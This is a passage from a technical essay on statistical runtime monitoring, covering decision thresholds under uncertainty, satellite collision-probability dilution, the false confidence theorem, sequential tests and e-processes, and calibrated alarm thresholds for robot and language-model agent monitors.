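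0.75 × (1% × 50) + 0.25 × (9% × 50) = 1.5

and intervening has an expected cost of 1.3. Both figures are the same as for a robot whose failure probability is known to be exactly 3%. This is true in general, because the cost of each option is a straight line in the failure probability, and the average of a straight line is its value at the average. The upper bound could be 9% or 30%, and as long as the mean is 3% the best decision is the same.

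Howard warns against using the median. In this example the median is 1%, which is below the threshold, so the robot would continue with a loss of 1.5 when stopping would have meant a loss of 1.3. Uncertainty about a small probability is usually lopsided like this, because the true value can be several times higher than the typical one but can't be below zero.

The posterior mean also reflects how much data there is. With a uniform prior, the mean failure rate is 1/12, or 8.3%, after 10 runs without a failure and 1/102, or about 1%, after 100. If the threshold is 2.5%, an alarm based on the mean sounds after 10 runs but not after 100. The raw failure rate is 0% in both cases. Part of the upper bound's appeal may therefore come from the use of raw rates, which don't adjust for the amount of data. An operator who adds a margin for uncertainty to the posterior mean counts some of that uncertainty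 twice.

*When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, a later article on risk analysis, supports Howard. Official guidance tells risk analysts to report how uncertain their probabilities are, but the article argues that this information often has no value, because it would not change any decision.

The argument requires costs to be linear, and with a fleet they may not be. If two robots share the same unknown failure probability, either 1% or 9% as above, the probability that both fail is 0.75 × 0.01² + 0.25 × 0.09² = 0.21%. With a known failure probability of 3%, it is 0.09%. One failure also raises the probability of the next from 3% to 7%, because it makes the 9% case more likely. Howard makes the same point about nuclear plants, where one failure can significantly raise the probability to assign to another. The operator can still use the mean if two failures cost exactly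 twice as much as one, but the spread of possible failure probabilities also matters if a second failure would close the warehouse.

### Reasons to use a bound anyway

The upper bound is the relevant number when an operator has to guarantee a low failure probability. For example, a safety authority may require evidence that the probability is below 1% before it lets a robot work near people, and a mean of 0.8% is not enough if the data are compatible with 4%. The lower bound is the natural choice when the operator needs good evidence that a run is failing before ending it, as a contract might require for a customer's job. In both cases the interval has to cover the failure probability of the run, which rules out the forest interval above.

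Another reason is dislike of ambiguity. Imagine one urn with equal numbers of black and white balls and a second with an unknown mixture. Someone with no reason to favour either colour should give white a probability of one half for both urns, but many people would rather bet on the first. *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983) treats this preference as one that a theory of decision should allow for. It replaces the single probability with a set of probabilities and a measure of how reliable they are. Nau, in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, similarly describes a belief by lower and upper probabilities, with a weight for the confidence in each.

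One way to decide with a set of probabilities is to choose the option whose worst expected cost is lowest. For the robot, the expected costs of intervening and continuing both rise with the failure probability, so the worst case for either option is the upper bound u. Replacing p with u in the first section's cost comparison gives the upper-bound rule with the ordinary threshold, C/(eL). The lower-bound rule suits an operator who wants to continue unless the case for stopping is clear, because if the lower bound is above the threshold, intervening has the lower expected cost for every probability in the interval. The two rules differ only when the threshold lies inside the interval, where choosing between them means choosing which action should be the default.

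If the mean is 1.5% and the upper bound is 3%, the upper-bound rule stops the robot, with an expected loss of 1.15, even though continuing has an expected loss of 0.75. Over thousands of such runs, an operator who follows the rule loses an average of 0.4 more per run than necessary, provided that the means are calibrated. Dislike of ambiguity alone seems a weak reason to accept that extra loss in a system that runs often.

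The most useful reply, I think, comes from a condition in Howard's own argument, which applies only to decisions made without further information. A monitor that checks at every step can often wait. Suppose that one more reading would reveal whether the robot's failure probability is 1% or 9%. At 1% it should continue, at a cost of 0.5, and at 9% it should stop, at a cost of 1 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.9. The expected cost of waiting is

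0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.85

compared with 1.3 for stopping now. Waiting would still break even if the delay halved the intervention's effectiveness from 80% to 40%. A robot whose failure probability is known to be exactly 3% gains nothing from the extra reading. The mean therefore settles what to do if the decision has to be made now, and the width of the interval helps to show whether it should be. A wide interval around the threshold is a reason to look again, as long as there is time.

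Satellite operators routinely delay decisions on avoidance manoeuvres. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, explain that deciding as late as possible helps because new tracking data usually make the calculated collision probability fall steeply as the close approach nears, and the manoeuvre turns out to be unnecessary.

### When worse data lower the estimate

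For satellites, poor data can do more than widen an interval. They can lower the estimate itself, and so turn off an alarm.

Several days before two objects pass each other in orbit, software predicts how far apart they will be and how large the error in that prediction may be. Picture a plane with one object at its centre. A circle around the centre, with a radius R equal to the combined radius of the two objects, marks the positions at which they would collide. The predicted position of the second object is at distance D from the centre, and its possible true positions form a bell-shaped cloud around that point with standard deviation S. The collision probability is the share of the cloud that lies inside the circle. When S is the same in all directions and much larger than R, it is approximately

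collision probability = R²/(2S²) × e^(−D²/(2S²))

For a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 200 metres, the formula gives:

| Standard deviation of the error | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 in a million |
| 141 m | 920 in a million |
| 1,000 m | 49 in a million |
| 2,000 m | 12 in a million |

A common threshold for a manoeuvre is a collision probability of 100 in a million. With good tracking, the probability for this pass is below the threshold, because a miss of 200 metres is then four standard deviations from a collision. With worse tracking, it is well above. With very bad tracking, it is below again, because the cloud covers such a large area that hardly any of it falls inside the circle. Engineers call this last decline probability dilution.

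Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, trace the decline to the fixed size of the region that counts as failure. They also explain why the decline looks wrong. If a faulty thruster gave a satellite random kicks, stronger kicks really would make a collision less likely, since the satellite could end up almost anywhere, but worse radar data don't change the satellite's path.

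Even a predicted direct hit, with D = 0, gives a collision probability of only R²/(2S²). When the error is ten times the combined radius, this is 0.5%, so an analyst will always calculate at least a 99.5% probability of safety, even for two satellites on a collision course. Balch and colleagues say that errors of this size or larger are usual. They calculated that, at a threshold of 440 in a million, which a NASA team was using, a real collision course would be recognised as high risk 91% of the time when the error is ten times the combined radius, 65% of the time at twenty times and never above about 34 times. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, the alarm can't sound until the error falls below about 170 metres.

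An operator who follows the estimate here behaves much like one who follows a lower bound, because an alarm becomes less likely as the tracking data become less informative.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues generalise this into a theorem about methods that turn data into a smooth probability distribution for an unknown quantity, as most Bayesian calculations do. For any such method, there is a false statement about the quantity to which the method assigns at least 99% belief in at least 95% of repetitions of the measurement. The same is true if the 99% and 95% are replaced by any other percentages below 100%.

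Because the distribution is smooth, a small enough region around the true value will almost always receive less than 1% of the probability. The false statement "the true value lies outside this region" therefore almost always receives more than 99%. For example, if a room is exactly 20 degrees, a reading from an ordinary thermometer will support near-certainty that the temperature is not within a millionth of a degree of 20.

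Balch and colleagues worry that a method can give high belief to the statement "these two satellites will miss each other" even when it is false, because the collision circle is tiny compared with the error. They would require a method to give a false statement 99% belief in no more than 1% of repetitions, and likewise for every other level. Ordinary confidence regions meet this requirement. For satellites, this means drawing an ellipsoid around each predicted position and manoeuvring whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, the rule would miss at most 0.227% of real collision courses, if the errors are normally distributed and their size is known. It works like an upper bound, since it raises the alarm whenever the data leave a collision plausible.

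One reply is that the theorem proves only that such false statements exist. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) accepts that their existence alone is no cause for concern, but says the satellite case matters because the statement has practical importance. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) identifies a class of statements that are free of the problem, including many one-sided ones. For example, if the measurement error is the same everywhere, the class includes the statement that an object lies east of a certain line. So a monitor that checks whether a car has drifted over the edge of its lane may avoid the problem, while one that checks whether a drone will hit a thin cable may not.

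Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, blame the Bayesian calculation rather than probability in general. The standard method starts by treating all positions in the plane as equally likely, then derives a distribution for the distance. This assumption favors large distances because there is far more area at large distances than at small ones. They instead build a confidence distribution directly for the distance, which gives intervals with correct coverage.

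In one example, a collision means a distance below 2. The true distance is 1.99, but the measured distance is 5, with an error standard deviation of 2.5. The Bayesian calculation gives a collision a probability of just under 5%, and its 90% interval, from 2.01 to 9.57, excludes a collision. The confidence distribution gives a collision 22% confidence, and its 90% interval, from 0 to 8.63, includes one. In repeated simulations, the Bayesian method gave a miss a higher probability as the noise increased, while the confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only 5% of cases.

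Balch and colleagues count confidence distributions among the methods that the theorem covers. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the theorem can't apply here, because it assumes a smooth distribution and this one places a lump of confidence on a distance of exactly zero. In the example, that lump accounts for 13.5 of the 22 percentage points. It guards against false confidence that the satellites will miss, though some false statements about very narrow ranges of distance can still receive high confidence. But the 22% figure doesn't mean that 22% of such passes end in a collision. If tracking errors are much larger than the actual distances, an alarm set at 5% confidence will sound for 95% of collision courses and nearly 95% of harmless passes.

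### What the stricter rules would cost

Operators object mainly to that false-alarm rate. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman agree that a low collision probability based on poor data doesn't prove safety, and they draw "no conclusion" from it. They still recommend that operators do nothing in such cases, because manoeuvres interrupt the mission and carry their own risks, and because about 95% of the debris that could destroy a satellite is too small to track. They argue that an operator who accepts that risk every day has no reason to make large manoeuvres whenever the data on a tracked object are ambiguous.

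They tested two alternatives on about 11,000 close approaches of twelve NASA satellites. One replaces the calculated probability with the highest value it could reach if better tracking shrank the error. In the table above, that value is 920 in a million for both of the last two rows. The other requires a manoeuvre whenever the 95% confidence region for the true position touches the collision circle. One day before the approach, the ordinary probability required 33 manoeuvres, the maximum probability 75 and the 95% region 335.

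Hejduk and Snow later counted how often dilution would change a decision, that is, how often the calculated probability was below the threshold but the maximum was above it. For satellites at 600 to 800 kilometres, this happened about once per satellite per year, roughly as often as an ordinary alarm. They think operators could handle these cases as exceptions. A rule based on regions of three standard deviations would have required 75 to 90 manoeuvres per satellite per year, which they consider more than most operators could or would carry out.

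But the ordinary rule would also miss some real collision courses. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman estimated that, one day ahead, an alarm at 100 in a million would detect an average of 71% of the Terra satellite's real collision courses with tracked objects, 70% of NOAA 20's and only 39% of the Fermi space telescope's.

They compare this with a test that starts by assuming a direct hit. It calculates the probability that measurement error alone would make the predicted miss at least as large as the one observed, and treats the pass as safe only if that probability is below a chosen level, α. The detection rate is then 1 − α, however poor the tracking. With α at 1 in 10,000, the test would catch 99.99% of direct hits but require about eight times as many manoeuvres. With α at 10%, it would still catch 90%, more than the ordinary rule does for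 any of the three satellites.

When the error is the same in all directions, the probability in this test is e^(−D²/(2S²)), which is the second factor in the formula for the collision probability. The first factor, R²/(2S²), causes dilution. Leaving it out guarantees a detection rate, but including it makes sense for estimating how many of the passes with a given probability end in a collision, since most poorly tracked passes are harmless.

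A low detection rate does not by itself prove that the estimate is wrong. If 2% of warehouse runs fail, a monitor with no sensors gives every run a failure probability of 2%. It never reaches the 2.5% threshold, so it detects nothing. Its probabilities are still calibrated, and leaving every run alone still costs less than stopping every run, as the first section showed. By the same reasoning, not raising an alarm could be the right response to bad tracking data if the collision probabilities were calibrated.

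Whether these collision probabilities are calibrated depends on the assumption that all positions in the plane are equally likely beforehand. Morris and colleagues point out that, over an unlimited plane, this assumption gives a collision essentially no prior probability, so they would expect the method to understate the risk. They compared the summed probabilities for 2021 to 2024 with a model's predictions based on debris density. The two agreed for the satellite NOAA 20, but the summed probabilities for ICESat-2 were much higher than the model's figure, the opposite of what they expected. Collisions are too rare to show which figure was right.

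## What happens to the bounds when the monitor checks at every step?

The bounds described so far are valid for a single calculation, but a monitor that recalculates its bound at every step has many chances to be wrong. If it makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Checks during a run are rarely independent, because each one uses all the earlier data plus a little more. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out to calculate how fast errors build up when checks overlap like this. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* quotes McPherson's later figure for medical trials, which is that ten tests at the 5% level on accumulating data give a false positive nearly 20% of the time. Ten independent tests would give one 40% of the time.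 In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), checking data with no real effect 100 times gave a false positive in 37.6% of cases. The overlap slows the growth in the false positive rate, but *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the rate can still reach 100% if the data never end.

Confidence intervals have the same problem, because a 5% test rejects a value exactly when the matching 95% interval leaves it out.

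The effect of checking at every step depends on which bound triggers the alarm. An alarm tied to the lower bound should rarely sound while the true probability is below the threshold, and each extra check is another chance for it to do so. An alarm tied to the upper bound should rarely stay silent while the true probability is above the threshold. Extra checks can't weaken this second guarantee because they can only add alarms, but some of those alarms will be false.

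### Dividing the error among the checks

The simplest fix is to divide the allowed chance of error among the checks. This works because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the checks are related. A monitor that makes 20 checks can run each with a 0.25% chance of error and keep the total chance at or below 5%.

Dividing a 5% error rate equally among the checks is stricter than necessary when their data overlap. With ten checks, it allows 0.5% each, but McPherson found that 1.07% each was strict enough in the trial scenario. If the checks are planned in advance, each can be allowed a higher error rate than equal division gives, as in many medical trials.

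Dividing the allowed error among the checks works badly when a monitor checks at every step. If a landing monitor checks 120 times and may stop at most 1% of safe landings, each check can have a false-alarm probability of only 0.0083%. By the rule of three, showing that one check meets this limit would take 36,000 safe approaches with no false alarm at that check. If nobody knows how long the run will last, check n can be given α/(n(n + 1)) of error, where α is the total allowed, because these shares add up to α. With α at 5%, the hundredth check gets 0.0005%.

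### Wald's sequential test

A better method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It combines the evidence from all the steps into one number and compares that number with fixed thresholds.

Suppose that a software agent repeats a failed action, which counts as a warning, in 20% of steps when a run is going well and in 3/7, or 43%, of steps when it is failing. The evidence starts at 1. A warning multiplies it by (3/7)/(1/5) = 2.14, because warnings are 2.14 times as common in failing runs. A quiet step multiplies it by (4/7)/(4/5) = 0.71. With α as the accepted chance of a false alarm and β as the accepted chance of a miss, Wald's thresholds are approximately

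alarm when the evidence reaches (1 − β)/α

accept the run as healthy when it falls to β/(1 − α)

For α = 5% and β = 10%, the two thresholds are 18 and 0.105. Four warnings in a row raise the alarm, and seven quiet steps in a row clear the run. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer steps on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

The proof requires independent steps and two known warning rates. A monitor also has a practical problem with the lower threshold, because a run that has looked healthy for seven steps can still start to fail. Most monitors therefore drop that threshold and watch until the end. But the evidence then keeps shrinking while the run goes well, by about 11% per step in this example, and a late failure has to make up the loss. (CUSUM, a related method that the section on warning time covers, limits this loss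 by resetting the evidence.)

### Bounds that hold at every check

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each check, that all contain the true value together in at least 95% of repetitions. Likelihood ratios give a simple way to build one for a failure rate. After k failures in n runs, calculate for every candidate rate p

ratio(p) = [average of qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all rates q from 0 to 1] / [pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

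The numerator measures how well the other possible rates explain the data on average, and the denominator measures how well p explains them. The interval consists of every p whose ratio is below 20.

The guarantee makes the intervals wider. For the earlier example of 3 failures in 100 runs, this method gives 0.15% to 13.0%, while the exact interval for a single calculation is 0.6% to 8.5%. For 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 2.9% instead of 1.2%. But the operator can check the results after every run, stop as soon as they are good enough, or add more runs if they are not.

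A sequence like this bounds a rate that stays constant from run to run. But the current run's failure probability changes during the run, so monitors that work inside a run mostly use the evidence directly.

### Why the evidence rarely reaches 20 by chance

Wald's ratio is an example of an e-process. This is a score that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1, whenever the monitor stops, if the hypothesis under test is true. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that under that hypothesis

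P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A monitor that raises the alarm when its score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often it checks.

To prove the bound, suppose the monitor stops when the score first reaches 20, or at the end of the run if it never does. The expected score when the monitor stops is at most 1. Runs that reach 20 contribute at least 20 times their probability to this expectation, and the others contribute at least zero. So 20 × P(reaching 20) ≤ 1, and the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20.

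Statisticians often describe the score as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. In the agent example, a healthy run multiplies the wealth by an average of 0.2 × 2.14 + 0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 1 per step, so the gambler can't expect to gain. Turning one dollar into 20 is therefore strong evidence that the hypothesis is wrong.

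The actual false-alarm rate is often far below the 5% limit. In a simulation from *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, an e-process with a threshold of 20 kept its false-alarm rate within 5%, but it rarely came near the threshold when there was no effect. One reason is that it spread its bets over many possible effect sizes, most of them far from any that occur. A monitor with a false-alarm rate well below its limit usually detects failures later than it could.

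### Betting on warnings from a coding agent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, turn this kind of bet into a monitor for software agents. At each step, the monitor checks simple facts about the run so far, such as whether a tool has failed or the agent has repeated an action. A learned set of rules combines the facts into a warning or no warning. With a reference level p₀ and a stake λ, the evidence is multiplied at each step by

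e^λ / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ) after a warning

1 / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ) after a quiet step

With p₀ = 0.2 and a stake that triples the weight of a warning (e^λ = 3), the denominator is 1.4. A warning multiplies the evidence by 2.14 and a quiet step multiplies it by 0.71, the same factors as in Wald's test above. Three warnings in a row bring the evidence to 9.8, and a fourth brings it to 21, past the threshold of 20. If one quiet step interrupts the four warnings, the evidence reaches 15, and crossing the threshold takes a fifth warning. In the long run, the evidence grows only if more than about 31% of steps give a warning.

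The monitor tests the hypothesis that warnings come, on average, no more often than the reference level. An alarm therefore means there have been too many warnings to explain by chance. It indicates a failing run only if successful runs mostly stay below the reference level, which the training has to ensure.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent must fix real problems in open-source software. The agent used Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, and solved fewer than one task in five. Using 180 runs, they searched through 5,356 yes-or-no facts to produce a monitor with seven rules. After step 50, the share of steps with a warning never exceeded 68% in about 90% of the successful training runs, and never fell below 88% in about 40% of the failing ones. They set the reference level halfway between these two figures, at 78%.

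Because the reference level is so high, a single warning multiplies the evidence by only 1.07, and a step without a warning cancels about four warnings. The alarm threshold was 100, which takes 73 warnings in a row to reach.

On the other 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failures (a detection rate of 29.6%) and 3 of the 22 successes (a false-alarm rate of 13.64%). Stopping early saved 34.46% of the tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. The agent completed 19 tasks instead of 22, but it used about 24% fewer tokens per completed task. Of the 32 alarms, 91% were correct, but stopping runs at random would have been correct 82% of the time because most runs failed.

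A threshold of 100 caps the false-alarm rate at 1% only for runs that stay below the reference level. The settings also let 10% of successful training runs exceed the lower of the two limits, so a false-alarm rate of about 11% would not be surprising. With only 22 successes, the exact 95% interval for the observed rate is 3% to 35%.

Two of the stopped runs show how poorly the evidence can predict the outcome. Both produced a warning at every step and stopped at step 73 with identical evidence, but one would have failed and the other would have succeeded. In the run that would have failed, the agent kept repeating an edit that failed because the text it was trying to replace did not exist. In the other, the agent had already made a change that would have solved the task, but early errors and a short history of repeated actions kept two of the rules active.

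Chen and colleagues also prove limits on the false-alarm and miss rates for a monitor learned and calibrated on the same runs. The proof assumes that new successful runs are statistically interchangeable with recorded ones, and likewise for failing runs, so the agent and its tasks must not change systematically. The runs don't have to be independent. The proof also assumes stability, meaning that replacing some of the training runs would barely change how the learned monitor behaves. Even with perfect stability, if there are only 34 successful training runs, the simplified formula for the limit allows a false-alarm rate of more than 36% at 95% confidence.

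### From verifier scores to evidence of failure

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed. An alarm means the run looks much more like past failures than past successes.

The method starts from a verifier, a separate model that scores each of the agent's steps. The evidence is a density ratio:

evidence = P(scores so far, in a failing run) / P(scores so far, in a successful run)

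If the ratio is exact, it is an e-process, and its logarithm grows faster on average in failing runs than that of any other e-process. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the current odds of failure divided by the odds at the start, so a classifier that estimates the failure probability from the scores is enough to estimate the ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues train a logistic regression for each step.

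This link means that the failure probability at an alarm threshold of 20 depends on the base rate. For a robot with a base rate of 2%, the odds of failure rise from 1:49 to 20:49, a probability of 29%. For an agent that fails half the time, the same evidence gives a probability of 95%. The warehouse robot from the first section should stop at a failure probability of 2.5%, which it reaches when the evidence is only 1.26. At that threshold, Ville's inequality guarantees only that false alarms occur in at most 80% of successful runs. A strict limit on false alarms can therefore make a monitor wait far longer than the costs justify.

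Repeated checks do not invalidate the cost rule in the same way. If the estimated failure probability is calibrated given everything the monitor has seen so far, at least 2.5% of the runs whose estimate reaches 2.5% go on to fail, however many checks came before. But calibration does not limit false alarms. In an example by Sadhuka and colleagues, 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the rest have a 50% chance. Stopping every run with less than a 1% chance of success would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

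The classifier only estimates the ratio, so with a threshold of 1/α the false-alarm rate may exceed α. Sadhuka and colleagues instead record the highest evidence value that each successful calibration run reached and set a threshold that few of those values exceed. A run triggers an alarm at some step if and only if its highest value exceeds the threshold, so this method accounts for every check. With their settings, limiting false alarms to 5% requires at least 116 successful calibration runs. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

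They tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions. They split the runs at random 50 times, each time using 20% for calibration and the rest for testing. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with a false-alarm budget of 40%.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score used directly | 60% | 84% |
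| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The rule based on Ville's inequality, which also used a randomly lowered threshold at the last step, exceeded its budget on four of the six datasets, which supports the decision to calibrate the threshold. E-valuator stayed within its budget on all six.

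Its advantage over the calibrated verifier score is harder to judge from these figures, because the verifier rule used only 12 points of its 40-point budget and a looser threshold would have caught more failures. The verifier writes its probabilities as text, so many runs may have had the same score, which would make the threshold hard to adjust finely. The next section covers a later test against a single calibrated threshold.

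On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average with a 30% budget, while the other rules took at least 6.8. Many of its alarms came right after the first step. In one comparison on the same problems, it kept 86% of the correct answers with 84% of the tokens, so it used only about 2% fewer tokens per correct answer. The other rules needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. On another dataset, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens, or about 11% fewer tokens per correct answer at best.

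### Checking a safety certificate during the run

A barrier certificate assigns a number to every state of a system. The number is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. By the same argument as for Ville's inequality, a system that starts in a state assigned 0.04 has at most a 4% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

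Engineers increasingly learn such functions from data. A learned function may break the third condition, or the system may change after training. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests that condition during the run, with the hypothesis that the barrier's expected value does not rise. An alarm means that the certificate can no longer be trusted, but it does not predict that the run will fail.

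At each step the evidence is multiplied by

1 + λ × (change in the barrier value)

The monitor sets λ before it measures the change in the barrier value. If the barrier value rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and λ is 10, the evidence grows by 20%. The monitor uses a larger λ when the barrier value has recently been rising steadily and sets λ to zero when it has been falling, so a long quiet period does not use up the evidence. It keeps λ at or below 1 divided by the current barrier value so the evidence can't become negative.

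The alarm threshold can change over the run. If K is the longest possible run, the threshold at step t is

(1/α) × e^(c(1 − t/K))

The threshold ends at 1/α for every c. A positive c makes early alarms harder to trigger, and a negative c makes them easier. The table gives the thresholds for α = 5% and K = 400. It also compares the proven limit on the alarm rate with the rate in simulations of a simple system with a valid certificate, measured from the worst of 1,000 starting points.

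| c | Threshold at the start | Halfway | At the end | Proven limit on false alarms | Highest rate in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.4 | 12 | 20 | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 1,092 | 148 | 20 | 5% | 0.1% |

The limits follow from Ville's argument. With c = −1, an alarm can sound at a score of about 7.4, so the limit is about 1/7.4. With c = 4, an alarm in the first half requires a score of at least 148, so the chance of a false alarm in that half is at most 0.7%. The limit for the whole run remains 5%.

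Cao and colleagues prove that a fixed schedule that drops below 1/α cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate of α for every e-process, so making early alarms easier weakens the guarantee. An operator could lower α to bring the limit for c = −1 back to 5%, but the threshold would then start at about 20 and rise to about 54, so it would never trigger an alarm earlier than a constant threshold of 20 would.

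A late-favouring threshold reduces detection only slightly when the evidence keeps growing. In two simulated systems with invalid certificates, the monitor's alarm rate exceeded the proven limit for 83% and 81% of starting points with c = −1, and for 80% and 78% with c = 4. The choice of c mattered much more for a simulated robot arm that moves objects under the control of a learned model. The researchers added faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand, and locked the joints when the monitor raised an alarm. A run was unsafe if the arm left its workspace, which happened in 46.1% of 180 faulty runs without a stop. The limits below are for α = 10%.

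| c | Proven limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm, without a stop | Unsafe runs with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27.1% | 76.1% | 10.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 72.8% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 10% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

None of the three settings raised an alarm in 30 fault-free runs, but with so few runs the false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. Stopping early also prevented few successes, because only 12 of the 180 faulty runs would have completed the task, and 10 still did with c = −1. These results favour the early alarm for this robot, but some faults drove the arm out of its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm.

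The guarantee covers one run at a time, because the evidence resets to 1 at the start of each run. To limit the chance of any false alarm over many runs, an operator can divide α among them. If the first run gets α/2 and each later run gets half the share of the one before, the tenth run's threshold is 20,480 when α is 5%.

In another simulated system, Cao and colleagues started with a valid certificate and made it invalid by adding a disturbance from step 100 onward. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, although none of the runs left the safe region. The alarms were justified as warnings about the certificate, but an operator who wanted to stop only failing runs would count them all as false.

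## How can a threshold keep false alarms within a set budget?

Suppose an operator can accept false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs. The operator can record the monitor's highest score in each of a set of past successful runs, then set the threshold so that at most 10% of these scores exceed it. E-valuator sets a threshold on its evidence values in a similar way. The method works for any score that tends to rise before a failure, even if the score is not a calibrated probability.

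The calibration runs don't need to include failures, because the false-alarm rate depends only on successful runs. This is very useful in robotics because, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, causing failures on purpose can endanger a robot and its surroundings, and robots can fail in too many ways to record them all.

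### Staying within the budget on average

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that compare a new case with recorded ones by rank. To set an alarm threshold, the operator sorts the peaks of n successful runs from lowest to highest and picks peak number

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the false-alarm budget. With 100 runs and a budget of 10%, this is the 91st lowest peak, so 9 of the 100 calibration runs would have triggered an alarm.

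With 9 runs and the same budget, the threshold is the highest of the 9 peaks. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 10 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has at most a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the threshold. With 8 runs, the threshold would have to be the ninth-lowest peak, but there are only eight, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. In general, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 successful runs.

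The proof assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old runs and the new one is equally likely. The proof holds no matter how the scores are distributed or how good they are.

However, the 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. If the threshold is the highest of n peaks, the chance that the monitor's true false-alarm rate exceeds f is (1 − f)ⁿ, assuming the runs are independent and ties are negligible. With 9 runs, the true rate has a 39% chance of being above 10% and a 13% chance of being above 20%. More runs make large errors less likely but don't remove the risk of exceeding the budget. With 100 runs and a threshold set for the same 10% average, the true rate has a 45% chance of being above 10%, but only about a 6% chance of being above 15%.

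Conformal risk control extends the method from yes-or-no errors to any loss between 0 and 1. It picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(total loss over the n calibration runs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss in the new run. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, the result is the same as the conformal threshold. But an operator could define the loss as the share of a successful run that a false alarm cuts off. Stopping a delivery robot with a tenth of its route left would then count as 0.1 instead of 1.

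The loss has to be monotone: making the monitor more sensitive must never reduce it. The share of a run that an alarm cuts off meets this condition. A loss that combines false alarms and missed failures does not, because it usually falls and then rises as the threshold goes down. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to a more general property called stability, which monotone losses always have.

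### Staying within the budget with high confidence

An operator usually calibrates a monitor once and then uses it for months, so a guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibration sets may not hold for the threshold in use. The operator can instead choose the lowest threshold whose upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is within the budget. The true rate is then within the budget with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set.

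Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give an exact version. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n peaks, then

P(true false-alarm rate exceeds α) ≤ P(at most n − k false alarms in n runs, if the rate is α)

The operator takes the smallest k for which the right-hand side is at most δ. With 100 calibration runs, a budget of 10% and δ = 5%, this allows 4 runs to exceed the threshold, compared with 9 for the conformal method. The higher threshold will miss more failures.

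The least demanding case is a threshold at the highest peak, with no false alarms among the calibration runs. The condition then becomes (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| False-alarm budget | Successful runs needed to meet it on average | Successful runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

(In their discussion, Tong and colleagues give 45 runs for a 10% budget with 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% budget with 90% confidence. By their own formula, the two numbers should be swapped.)

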